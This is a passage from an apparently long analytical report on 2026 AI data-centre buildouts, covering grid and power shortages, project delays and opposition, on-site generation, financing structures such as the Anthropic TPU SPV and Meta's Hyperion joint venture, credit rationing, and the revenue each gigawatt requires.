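The 43 GW for 2027 is equivalent to about 33 GW of computing equipment, which is consistent with the 38 GW ceiling estimated from wafers. American sites will be scarcer than chips if SynMax is right about 2027, but chips could be scarcer if Goldman is right, depending on how much of the new space goes to ordinary servers. Each of these numbers could easily be off by a third, so the comparison mainly suggests that the supplies of chips and sites are not far apart.

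Forecasts for the whole world differ even more. *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (Yu, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. That is an average draw of 108 GW, up from 55. Goldman expects American data centres alone to draw 66 GW in 2027.

### Evidence of delay

The grid is short of power plants as well as connections. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, Ohio and New Jersey, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available. Its December 2025 auction, for the year starting in June 2027, reached the price ceiling and still ended 6,623 megawatts short of PJM's target, a figure that *AI infrastructure supply and demand* repeats. PJM wanted a reserve of about 20 percent above peak demand and got about 15. That doesn't make blackouts certain, but it leaves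 little capacity for new data centres. Most new gas plants in the region will not be in service before 2029, according to S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand*, partly because the transformers that connect power plants to the grid now take more than three years to arrive.

Satellite images suggest that many builders are behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays* describes a Financial Times report, based on SynMax data, of possible delays at 40 percent of AI data centre sites, with some projects for Microsoft and OpenAI more than three months late. The companies denied it. They may be right, since satellite images don't show work indoors, but company statements are not very reliable either. For example, the developer Fermi announced in February that the first phase of construction at its huge Texas site was almost complete. Cleanview's *The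 World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* reports that later satellite images showed no sign of significant construction after the announcement.

Counts of blocked data centre projects vary a lot. The data firm RegLayer found at least 47 large American projects that had been delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and called its count conservative. The Financial Times published the figure in October, and Parekh (2026) cites it in *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers*. But Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports more than 47 in the first quarter alone. The research group Data Center Watch counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Much of the difference is probably because RegLayer included only large projects.

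*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter and halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment. At $45 billion per gigawatt, including chips, that is only 1.4 GW. If the $64 billion covers buildings and power but no chips, it is 4 to 5 GW.

Bernstein estimates that only about 35 percent of the planned American pipeline is credible, a figure Parekh also takes from the Financial Times. The estimate is a good reason to distrust announcements, but it doesn't show that sites are scarce. Developers often apply in several regions for one project and then build at the best site. Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025* put the pipeline at 241 GW at the end of 2025, with 33 percent under active development. If 35 percent of those 241 GW are credible, that leaves 84 GW, or about ten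 years of building at the 2025 rate.

Local opposition may matter more in the long run. By October, more than 1,000 American communities had tried during the year to introduce moratoria or other restrictions, according to Financial Times research that Parekh cites. *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk* (Walton, 2026) reports that in August the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that a moratorium in Texas put 20 percent of the national pipeline at risk of delay. Three months earlier, Goldman had named Texas as one of the places where new power plants would best keep up with data centres. After the November elections, the analytics firm Orennia saw new risk for 191 GW of planned capacity, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026).

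This 191 GW is almost four times what Goldman expects builders to add in 2026 and 2027 combined, so most of it must be planned for 2028 or later. Projects already under construction are safer, because their developers usually have permits, equipment and money in place.

Europe has similar problems. Public opposition has disrupted about $42 billion of investment there, according to STL Partners research reported in The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects* (2026). In October Microsoft reportedly pulled out as the main customer of a planned site in Loughton, near London, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s.

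### Ways round the grid

The main alternative is to burn gas on site. The costs and times below are rough industry figures for 2025 and 2026.

| Option | Cost per kilowatt | Wait for new orders | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, efficient gas plants | $2,000 to $3,000 | 5 years or more | few production slots |
| Small turbines and gas engines | $1,500 to $2,000 | 1 to 3 years | use more fuel |
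| Fuel cells | $3,000 to $4,000 | often under a year | expensive |
| Batteries (four hours) | about $1,000 | 1 to 2 years | store power but don't produce it |

GE Vernova, one of the biggest turbine makers, told investors in July that it was mostly sold out through 2030. Smaller suppliers have filled part of the gap. TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026) mentions at least 12 manufacturers with sizeable orders for American data centres, including Korea's Doosan, which is supplying about 2 GW to xAI. New competitors won't appear quickly, because developing a turbine takes seven to ten years.

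A site without a grid connection also needs spare generators for when others break down. A data centre with 1 GW of IT power needs about 1.3 GW in total, so a developer might install 1.7 GW, about a third more. At $2,000 per kilowatt, all these generators cost about $3.5 billion, or some 8 percent of the site's total cost. Gas turbines also pollute the air. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near xAI's first data centre after the company installed turbines there, and this kind of pollution leads other towns to refuse permits.

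Batteries smooth out the sudden jumps in power use during AI training and can carry a site through a few hours of peak demand. Colossus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, both have large battery projects, and Michigan regulators approved contracts for nearly 1.4 GW of storage to help power an Oracle data centre, according to S&P Global (2026).

Batteries also make it easier for a data centre to use less grid power when demand peaks. Utilities build the grid for the few hottest or coldest hours of the year, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the existing American grid could supply another 76 GW if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25 percent, with the cuts made at peak times. For a single site, that is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year.

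Few data centres have taken that deal, although it looks like a very good one. Customers expect their rented computers to run without interruption, pausing thousands of chips at short notice is technically awkward, and a utility has to trust that the site will switch off. The 76 GW is also usable only if local lines can carry the power to the data centres, and a lack of local line capacity is often the actual problem.

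A company can also split a training run across sites that have spare power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW training run that could use spare capacity at 23 existing gas plants, with the sites connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. Epoch expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites before they try this.

### Why builders can pay a high price for power

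Electricity is cheap compared with the chips that use it. A site with 1 GW of IT power that needs 1.3 GW in total and runs at 70 percent of capacity on average would use about 8 million megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost $640 million. If the site has $34 billion of chips and servers that last five years and $11 billion of buildings that last twenty, they would cost $7.4 billion a year before interest. Electricity would therefore be about 8 percent of these combined annual costs.

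Doubling the price of electricity would cost another $640 million a year. But $34 billion of idle chips and servers lose about $570 million of value a month, so a builder should be willing to pay double for a year to avoid a five-week delay. Flexible power use is an even better deal, because stopping for 22 hours a year wastes about $17 million of chip time, while each week of waiting for the grid costs $130 million.

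Ostrovsky similarly argues that companies that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power. This argument is strongest for equipment that other industries also want. Data centres account for only about 20 percent of GE Vernova's turbine orders, so AI companies can outbid other buyers, as they once outbid phone makers for wafers. GE Vernova's turbine orders in the first half of 2026 were priced 20 percent higher than those in late 2025. But paying more can't get a utility to finish a transmission line next month, and it may not persuade a town that opposes the data centre.

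### Power or wafers?

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 report from Epoch AI, predicted that power would limit AI first and chip production second. CNAS thinks this is roughly what happened, with power the most common limit in 2024 and 2025 and chips taking over in 2026. In late 2025 Microsoft named energy as its main concern, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. But C.C. Wei of TSMC said, "The bottleneck is TSMC's wafer supply, not the power consumption."

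Part of the disagreement is about timing. Nadella was describing chips Microsoft had ordered long before and sites it needed right then, while Wei was turning down orders for chips that wouldn't need power for at least a year.

The bottleneck also differs between companies. Suppose one company has chips for 3 GW but sites with power for only 2 GW, and another has sites with power for 2 GW but chips for only 1 GW. Together they have enough of both for 4 GW, but they can run only 3 GW unless the second company rents its spare site capacity to the first. Such deals are common. Google, for example, rents capacity from other companies as a stopgap.

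On a tour of Chinese AI centres, the China analyst Rui Ma met people who treated energy as a given, according to Fortune (2025). But China is short of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's big data centres has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Power shortages persisted in 2026 even as chips became scarcer. In July Microsoft added its first paragraph on power availability to its list of business risks. In August the server maker Supermicro blamed low revenue partly on customers who lacked power, cooling or networking. SynMax's *Placing the Bust* goes further, arguing that power is the scarce resource and that any glut will be in chips. The paper is right that unused chips lose value much faster than a powered site. But a glut would require chipmakers to produce more chips than builders can plug in, and chipmakers have so far been very careful to avoid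 that.

Expected power shortages discourage chipmakers from expanding. In the earlier example, a gigawatt of chips brings in $65 billion over its life, with a profit of $20 billion. If that life is five years, each year without power costs $13 billion in revenue, and a delay of about 18 months wipes out the profit. A data centre builder that expects to wait longer than that will order its chips later, which gives chipmakers less reason to expand. If power then arrives earlier than expected, perhaps because turbine makers deliver faster or a state lifts its moratorium, there won't be enough factories to make the extra chips.

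## How buildouts are paid for: cash flow, loans and supplier guarantees

In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, more than their operating cash flow (what remains of customers' payments after running costs) of $542.9 billion. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that this had never happened before in figures going back to 2011. Until 2026, these five companies could have paid for all their building themselves. Now F, the money limit in the earlier model, depends partly on lenders and shareholders, even for the richest builders.

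Simone Lenzu of the New York Fed dates this crossover to late 2025 in Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026). That date looks too early for these five companies, which still had $143.5 billion left over in the first nine months of that year. Ehsan's figures imply that their capex has since doubled, while their operating cash flow has grown about 29 percent.

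### Where cash flow runs out

Only Microsoft among the four hyperscalers covered its capex in the third quarter of 2026.

| July to September 2026, billions of dollars | Operating cash flow | Capex | Left over | Capex planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 45 | 78.7 | −33.5 | about 220 |
| Alphabet | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195 to 205 |
| Meta | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135 to 145 |
| Microsoft | 58.0 | 39.4 | 18.6 | 170 |

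Most of the capex figures and all the plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon's shortfall comes from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (Yicai, 2026), and Meta's from *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (EconoTimes, 2026). Amazon's and Meta's operating cash flows are inferred from the next two columns. Amazon's could be off by a few billion because its capex figure includes some leased equipment.

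Amazon has the largest gap. Amazon (2026) reported that its operating cash flow over twelve months rose 29 percent to $168.3 billion, but it still spent $42.4 billion more than it took in. Its planned capital spending for 2026 is more than 70 percent above the $128 billion it spent in 2025.

Alphabet's cash shortfall is partly temporary. During the quarter, it paid a European Union fine of $5.2 billion, according to Yicai, and put another $3.2 billion into inventory. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that inventory had grown more than fivefold since the start of the year. Alphabet now sells complete TPU systems to other companies and has to pay for the parts first. Without the fine and the added inventory, its free cash flow would have been roughly zero.

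Microsoft's surplus is also partly the result of other companies delivering data-centre capacity late. Microsoft had the money, but the delays left its capex about $5 billion below plan, at $45.2 billion. That figure includes finance leases, which spread the payment for equipment over several years. Microsoft has cut its plan for 2026 by $5 billion for the same reason, and expects to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter.

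None of the four has given a spending figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Based on these and similar remarks, Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about $1 trillion combined. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company can fund its plan.

How much outside money that takes depends on three things:

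outside money = capex + dividends and share buybacks − operating cash flow

For the five companies in the first nine months of 2026, this comes to 556.9 + 50.6 − 542.9, or about $65 billion, which they covered by borrowing, selling shares and drawing on savings. If their operating cash flow keeps growing by 29 percent a year, it will reach about $935 billion in 2027. Dividends would take perhaps $50 billion of that. Fitzgerald's $1 trillion, plus $100 billion for Oracle, would leave a gap of about $215 billion. The $1.3 trillion that Nvidia's managers expect would leave a gap of about $415 billion. If operating cash flow grew by only 15 percent, both gaps would be $100 billion larger.

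Even $415 billion is less than half a year of these companies' operating cash flow, and most of them have little debt for their size. They could borrow that much for a year or two without much difficulty. But Yicai reports that S&P expects these five companies and SpaceX, as a group, to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027 and not to recover until 2029. By then the shortfalls would add up to considerable debt.

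### From the cheapest money to the most expensive

Companies usually spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell shares last, which economists call the pecking order. Outside investors know less about a project than its managers do, so they demand a higher return for the risk of being misled. Shareholders demand the highest return because they are paid last.

| Source of money | Example | Yearly cost |
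|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | Microsoft, third quarter of 2026 | no interest |
| A hyperscaler's own bonds | Meta, October 2025 (estimate) | about 5.5% |
| SPV with a strong company behind it | Anthropic's TPUs, supported part | 5.75% |
| SPV with a strong company behind it | Meta's Hyperion data centre | 6.58% |
| Building debt with conditional support | Lake Mariner, for Anthropic | 7.75% |
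| Debt against chips, no support | Anthropic's TPUs, unsupported part | 8.5% |
| High-yield bonds | CoreWeave, 2025 | 9 to 9.25% |
| New shares | Alphabet, 2026 | no interest, but investors expect perhaps 10% |

The deals date from different months, so small differences between them mean little. (High-yield bonds are those of companies that rating agencies consider fairly likely to default.)

Using cash flow for buildouts has a cost, because the money could have gone to shareholders. The five companies cut their buybacks by 83 percent, from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026. That freed $68 billion for building, but the remaining buybacks are too small to free that much again.

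Bonds are the next source of funding. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from them in the third quarter, and at the end of October Microsoft priced a $25 billion issue, its first in dollars since 2017. Microsoft didn't need the money to cover that quarter's spending, but it may have wanted to borrow before its surplus disappeared.

Leases let a company use a building without paying for it up front. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Moody's put the hyperscalers' lease commitments at about $970 billion in early 2026, of which $660 billion did not yet appear on their balance sheets. Purchase contracts add to these commitments. Alphabet has promised to pay $924 billion for equipment, energy and other supplies, and another $152 billion mainly for leases that haven't started. Together, these equal more than six years of its operating cash flow, and some of the payments fall after 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google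 ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). Chipmakers want commitments like these before they build factories, but the commitments also leave Alphabet less room to cut back if its sales disappoint.

Neoclouds have much less cash, so they borrow against the chips they buy and their customer contracts. CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion in 2024 from lenders led by Blackstone and Magnetar. Such loans are risky if the contract ends before the loan does. One CoreWeave loan runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it (Schmedders 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*). During those months, the lenders depend on CoreWeave finding new customers for old chips. Nvidia has reduced this risk by promising to buy CoreWeave's unsold computing capacity until 2032.

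Nobody knows what a five-year-old accelerator will be worth in 2031, so lenders can't value accelerators as collateral the way they value aircraft. They have long experience of similar loans against aircraft, which can fly for decades, and they can look up what a ten-year-old one sells for.

Alphabet raised $12.4 billion in the third quarter by selling shares, even though this is the most expensive way for a healthy company to raise money. The sale equaled only about 0.4 percent of its market value. Alphabet could have borrowed the same amount cheaply, so it probably wanted to protect its credit rating. A company can therefore reach its own limit on debt well before lenders refuse it.

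### Anthropic's TPUs and Broadcom's promise

Anthropic needed more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and didn't have the cash for them. In the deal Epoch AI describes, a special purpose vehicle (SPV) called AI XPV Platform borrows the money, buys the TPU racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt with interest. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

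Investors led by Apollo committed $34.5 billion. They hand it over in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so the debt never gets far ahead of the equipment behind it. By summer 2027 they should have paid out about $24 billion. The debt has three classes, called tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | first | yes |
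| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | first | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | after A1 and A2 | no |

Broadcom earns money when Google builds more TPUs, and its backstop requires no cash upfront. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The sale proceeds go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom pays whatever they are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

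Suppose the SPV draws all the money and repays it in equal yearly amounts, and Anthropic defaults after two years. The A lenders are still owed about $19 billion and the B lenders about $2.9 billion. If the racks sell for $15 billion, the A lenders get all of it, Broadcom pays them the remaining $4 billion, and the B lenders get nothing. If the racks sell for $20 billion, the A lenders get their $19 billion without any help from Broadcom, and the B lenders get the other $1 billion and lose about $1.9 billion.

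The second case shows why the gap between 5.75 and 8.5 percent overstates the value of the backstop. A2 lenders accept less interest both because Broadcom supports them and because the B lenders take the first losses. If an A2 tranche without Broadcom's support had paid 7 percent, for example, the backstop would be worth 1.25 percentage points, or $375 million a year on $30 billion. The full gap of 2.75 points, or $825 million a year, is an upper limit on its value.

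The backstop's main effect, though, may have been to raise the amount lenders would lend, which a comparison of interest rates wouldn't show. They lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, but nobody knows whether they would have lent another $30 billion without it, at 7 percent or at 10.

Broadcom's guarantee is also less safe than it looks, because Anthropic would most likely default during a slump in AI, when used racks would sell badly and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. Broadcom is large and profitable, but if it makes similar guarantees for many gigawatts, lenders will start to examine its debts as carefully as Anthropic's.

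### Five buildings and Google's promise

The TPUs also need buildings with power, and five project companies have borrowed $15.2 billion to construct them. Fluidstack, a cloud company, will rent the finished sites and provide the capacity to Anthropic. The largest of the five, Meridian Arc, has 430 megawatts of IT power and $5.7 billion of debt. The lenders provide the money during construction, before any rent comes in.

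Lake Mariner is an example of how companies divide the risk of a buildout. TeraWulf is building 378 megawatts there with $3.2 billion of debt and has promised to finish the buildings. Fluidstack then rents them for ten years, with two options to extend for five years each. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a lump sum towards the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire TeraWulf shares.

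Google's promise takes effect only when each lease begins, so it doesn't protect lenders against a building that opens late or not at all. That probably helps explain why Lake Mariner pays 7.75 percent, two percentage points more than the supported TPU debt, although Google is at least as strong a backer as Broadcom. The delays described above are common enough to worry lenders.

These deals made lenders willing to finance land with permits and a grid connection, and they let five sites go ahead at once. Their terms are unusually favourable because two suppliers wanted Anthropic to succeed with TPUs. A neocloud that rents out ordinary Nvidia chips to many small customers has no company like Google guaranteeing its rent.

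### Hyperion: borrowing without showing the debt

Meta could easily borrow in its own name, but it chose a more expensive way to pay for Hyperion, a data centre of about 2 gigawatts in Louisiana. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, borrowed about $27 billion, or about 90 percent of the project's value.

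The bond issue, one of the largest corporate issues in history, pays for the site and its buildings, at about $15 billion per gigawatt. Tenants of such campuses usually provide the computing equipment themselves. At the price of Anthropic's systems, that equipment would cost Meta nearly $70 billion more, so the bonds cover less than a third of the cost of the finished data centre.

Meta, the only tenant, has agreed to five four-year leases running from 2029 to 2049, and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves, the owners put the site up for sale, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. Suppose Meta leaves in 2037, when the venture still owes about $20 billion and the guaranteed minimum is also $20 billion. If the site sells for $12 billion, Meta pays the other $8 billion. Lenders are therefore relying on Meta whether it stays or leaves, and S&P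 rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta.

Under American accounting rules, Meta didn't have to record either the future rent or the guarantee as a debt, although it is certain to owe one or the other. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this arrangement cost Meta at least one percentage point of extra interest, or more than $5 billion over the life of the bond. He put the difference at 1.2 points in a later talk on his paper. In return, Meta's reported debt stays low and investors may keep valuing it as a software company, which he thinks is worth far more than $5 billion. He may be right, but the benefit lasts only as long as investors overlook a debt that analysts have written about for a year.

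Hyperion should bring in $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on its debt, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's paper. Schmedders calls that wafer-thin. If the venture repays $27 billion in equal yearly payments over the 20 years of leases, it owes about $2.5 billion a year, including interest, and has about $300 million to spare, which an 11 percent fall in income would use up.

Thin cover is less alarming here than it would be for an ordinary office block. Meta's rent is fixed by contract, so income shouldn't fall much while Meta stays, and the guarantee protects lenders if it leaves. The danger is greater before 2029, when a delay or extra building costs could use up the spare cash before the first rent arrives.

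Meta has repeated the arrangement in El Paso, Texas, where funds run by BlackRock own 80 percent of the venture, which raised about $12.5 billion. S&P later gave Meta a negative outlook and extended it to both ventures' debt, as Schmedders notes. An investor who bought both bonds to spread the risk was therefore exposed to Meta's credit in both.

### What a higher interest rate costs

A loan with equal yearly payments costs, for each dollar borrowed,

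m = r/(1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly interest rate and n the number of years. With no interest, m would simply be 1/n. The formula follows from the rule that the payments, discounted at the rate r, must add up to the dollar that the lender handed over.

The payments below are for a gigawatt like Anthropic's, with $34.5 billion of debt for the TPU systems and $10.6 billion for the buildings.

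| Yearly payments in billions of dollars, rounded | 5.75% on chips, 7% on buildings | 8.5% on both | 15% on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, over 5 years | 8.1 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Buildings, over 15 years | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Total | 9.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Raising the interest rate from 5.75 to 15 percent increases payments on the five-year chip loan by about 26 percent. Raising it from 7 to 15 percent increases payments on the 15-year building loan by 56 percent, because interest has more time to build up on a longer loan. At the lower rates, interest makes up 39 percent of total payments on the buildings but only 15 percent on the chips. The rest repays the amount borrowed, which is the same at any interest rate.

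Since most of the money goes on chips, the total rises by only 30 percent even at 15 percent interest. In the earlier example, a gigawatt brought in $13 billion a year for five years. A builder paying 15 percent would have about $0.9 billion a year left, slightly more than its electricity bill, so it could pay its debts but would make almost no profit. At 8.5 percent, it would have $3 billion a year left.

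An ordinary rise in interest rates should therefore do little to stop a builder that has customers. It would hurt developers more, since they borrow for buildings and often agree the rent years in advance. This may matter less as spending shifts towards chips. About 75 percent of Microsoft's capex in the third quarter went on short-lived equipment, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (Cailian Press, 2026). But a builder has to repay loans for short-lived equipment quickly and then finance the next generation of chips, so it needs willing lenders again within five years.

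### When lenders refuse at any rate

Lenders often turn a borrower down instead of asking for a higher rate, which economists call credit rationing. The standard explanation comes from Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss, who showed in 1981 that a higher rate can leave the lender worse off. It makes the payments harder to meet and drives away cautious borrowers, and those who still want the loan tend to have riskier plans.

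This table covers a hypothetical one-year loan to a neocloud, where lenders get back half of what they lent if the neocloud defaults. The chances of default are invented.

| Interest rate | Chance of default | Lender's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3% | 7.2% |
| 12% | 6% | 8.3% |
| 15% | 11% | 7.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 6.0% |

The lender's expected return from this neocloud is highest when it charges about 12 percent interest, but even then the return is below 9 percent. If the lender can expect 9 percent from another loan, it won't lend to the neocloud at all. Offering to pay 20 percent wouldn't help, because the lender's expected return would be even lower.

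The neocloud in the earlier example had $90 billion, enough to build 2 GW. More expensive loans would cut its profit, but it would still build 2 GW as long as some profit remained. If lenders withdrew half the money, it could build only 1 GW, no matter how profitable the second would have been.

Lenders also have limits on how much they can put into one company or industry, and few investors are willing to buy very large deals. Funds run by the bond manager Pimco put about $18 billion into Hyperion's debt, two-thirds of the total, and another $10 billion into a data centre for Oracle in April 2026. By late October Pimco had sold about half of both. If Pimco had declined in 2025, Beignet, the company that issued Hyperion's debt, would have had to find many more buyers or raise less.

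Supplier guarantees counter credit rationing by making the lender's return depend on a safer company. In the table above, a full guarantee from a company that never defaults would let the neocloud borrow at close to the guarantor's own rate. Broadcom's promise may therefore have secured loans that lenders would otherwise have refused at any interest rate.

High spreads suggest that money is scarce, but rationing also makes this sign from the earlier table less reliable, because spreads measure only the loans that lenders were willing to make. If lenders turn away the weakest borrowers completely, the average spread can stay the same or even fall. Withdrawn deals and postponed projects are better evidence of scarcity.

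Average loan spreads before 2026 were also a poor guide to how lenders price gigawatt-scale data centers. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), studied private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. AI companies paid 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark rate, and other borrowers paid 6.1. The bulletin points out that share prices implied extraordinary growth at the same AI companies, so either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much. However, its AI group also includes data and cloud software companies, and the group's average loan was only $169 million.

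### Is there enough money?

In a 2025 estimate cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley projected that spending for the hyperscalers' computing needs would total $2.9 trillion over 2025 to 2028, with more than half coming from outside capital. About $800 billion would come from private credit, $200 billion from corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, which packages loans or rents into securities. For comparison, subprime mortgages backed about $2 trillion of securities in 2007.

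That estimate is already too low. It averages $725 billion a year, and the five largest companies alone will spend more than that in 2026.

The American corporate bond market can probably absorb what the hyperscalers need. Companies sell roughly $2 trillion of bonds in a normal year, so a funding gap of $215 billion to $415 billion in 2027 would be 11 to 21 percent of that. The hyperscalers are among the safest borrowers in the world, and investors would buy their bonds at a slightly higher interest rate. But many funds limit how much of any one company's debt they hold, and five companies would do most of the borrowing.

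Private credit is a smaller market. Aldasoro and colleagues, writing for the BIS, put it at a little over $2.2 trillion, with more than $200 billion lent to AI companies, almost 8 percent of all private credit loans. They expected loans to AI companies to reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The platform behind Anthropic's TPUs hopes to finance equipment through 2028 that would cost about $690 billion, on the earlier estimate. Banks and insurers would provide some of that, but this one lending programme could exceed the top of the BIS forecast for 2030 by 2028.

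The comparison with GDP depends on what one counts. Van Nieuwerburgh compares average yearly investment in several American booms:

| Boom | Investment, percent of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railroads, 1865 to 1890 | 2.4 |
| Electrification, 1905 to 1925 | 1.1 |
| Interstate highways, 1956 to 1973 | 1.6 |
| Telecoms and fibre, 1996 to 2003 | 0.8 |
| AI, 2025 to 2032 (projected) | 2.8 |

The BIS economists find the AI buildout much less exceptional. By their count, spending on data centres and computer factories was about 1 percent of GDP in mid-2025. The increase was similar in size to the American shale oil boom and half as large as the rise in computer investment during the 1990s. Japan's commercial property boom in the 1980s and Australia's mining boom in the 2000s were more than five times as large relative to GDP.

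The two comparisons differ mostly because one measures what companies had spent by 2025 and the other what they might spend by 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure assumes 200 GW of new American data centres at $41 billion per gigawatt, and developers will probably cancel many of those projects. If they built half, the figure would be 1.4 percent. But spending in 2026 is closer to his projection than to the BIS figure. The nearly $800 billion that Nvidia's managers expect from the top five cloud companies is about 2.5 percent of American GDP, although some of it goes on foreign sites or things like Amazon's warehouses.

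Countries have financed investment on this scale before, so the size of the economy sets no obvious limit. The tighter limit is how much particular lenders will risk on AI. Hyperscalers can issue bonds, and can still cut dividends or sell shares. Neoclouds and developers depend much more on private credit and high-yield bonds, where a few large funds can decide whether a project goes ahead.

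## The revenue that the spending requires

Lenders will keep financing AI only if they expect the borrowers' customers to pay for it eventually. A chip has to earn back its price within a few years, before newer ones do the same work for much less. Builders choose the size of a data centre years before it opens, so much of their spending in 2026 is based on sales they only expect to make. Those sales have to cover the fixed payments owed to lenders, but they have to be a good deal larger to justify share prices, which already reflect years of expected growth.

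### Revenue per gigawatt

At the interest rates Epoch AI reports for the debt behind Anthropic's buildout, loan payments come to about $9.4 billion a year per gigawatt. The owner also has other costs.

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Chip debt, over 5 years | 8.2 |
| Building debt, over 15 years | 1.2 |
| Return on the developer's own money | 0.6 |
| Electricity | 0.6 |
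| Staff, repairs and insurance | 0.5 |
| Total | about 11 |

The third row assumes that the developer invested $3.4 billion and wants a 15 percent annual return. The figure for staff, repairs and insurance is a guess.

Few companies can borrow on Anthropic's terms. A company that paid for the same gigawatt itself and wanted a 12 percent return would need about $13 billion a year.

A lab that rents the gigawatt has to charge its own customers more than the rent, because it also pays researchers and salespeople. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. At that ratio, a lab that pays $11 billion a year for a gigawatt needs about $19 billion in annual sales.

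### How long a chip earns money

Nobody knows how long the current chips will be worth running. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) assumes four years. In 2025 Amazon shortened the useful life it assumes in its accounts for some servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own assumption to five and a half.

The last column below is for a company that uses a third of its capacity to train models. Training earns nothing directly, so the other two-thirds must bring in all the required revenue.

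| Chips last | Revenue needed per gigawatt, billions of dollars a year | Needed from each gigawatt that serves customers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16 | 24 |
| 4 years | 13 | 19 |
| 5 years | 11 | 17 |
| 7 years | 9 | 14 |

Chips often keep working longer than five years, and running a gigawatt of them costs only about $1.1 billion a year in electricity and staff. An owner who has already paid for old chips will keep running them as long as they earn more than that. But old chips may not earn much. If rents fell by 30 percent a year, the chips would have to bring in about $14 billion in their first year to repay the debt in five years, rather than $8.2 billion every year. With seven years to repay, they would still need $13 billion in the first year, because the last two years would add so little revenue.

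If rents fall quickly, a long chip life therefore helps much less than the table suggests, and a delay in finishing the building wastes the chips' most valuable months. Anthropic's five-year lease leaves most of this risk with Anthropic. If rents fell 30 percent a year, it would pay the full price in the fifth year for TPUs that rent for a quarter of what they did in the first.

### What AI companies earn

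By the earlier estimate, the AI chips sold in 2026 amount to about 18 GW of computing equipment. At $11 billion in annual revenue per gigawatt, paying for them requires about $200 billion a year. According to a summary of Exponential View's *The State of the AI Economy*, the generative AI industry had revenue of $110 billion in 2025 and was on track for $175 billion in 2026. One year's chips therefore require more revenue than the entire industry takes in, and that revenue also has to cover chips from earlier years.

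The comparison is a bit unfair, because Meta and Google also use AI chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos. Those chips pay for themselves through advertising sales, which don't count as AI revenue.

Anthropic has grown faster than any other large AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. But quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, and the increase in quarterly revenue fell from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

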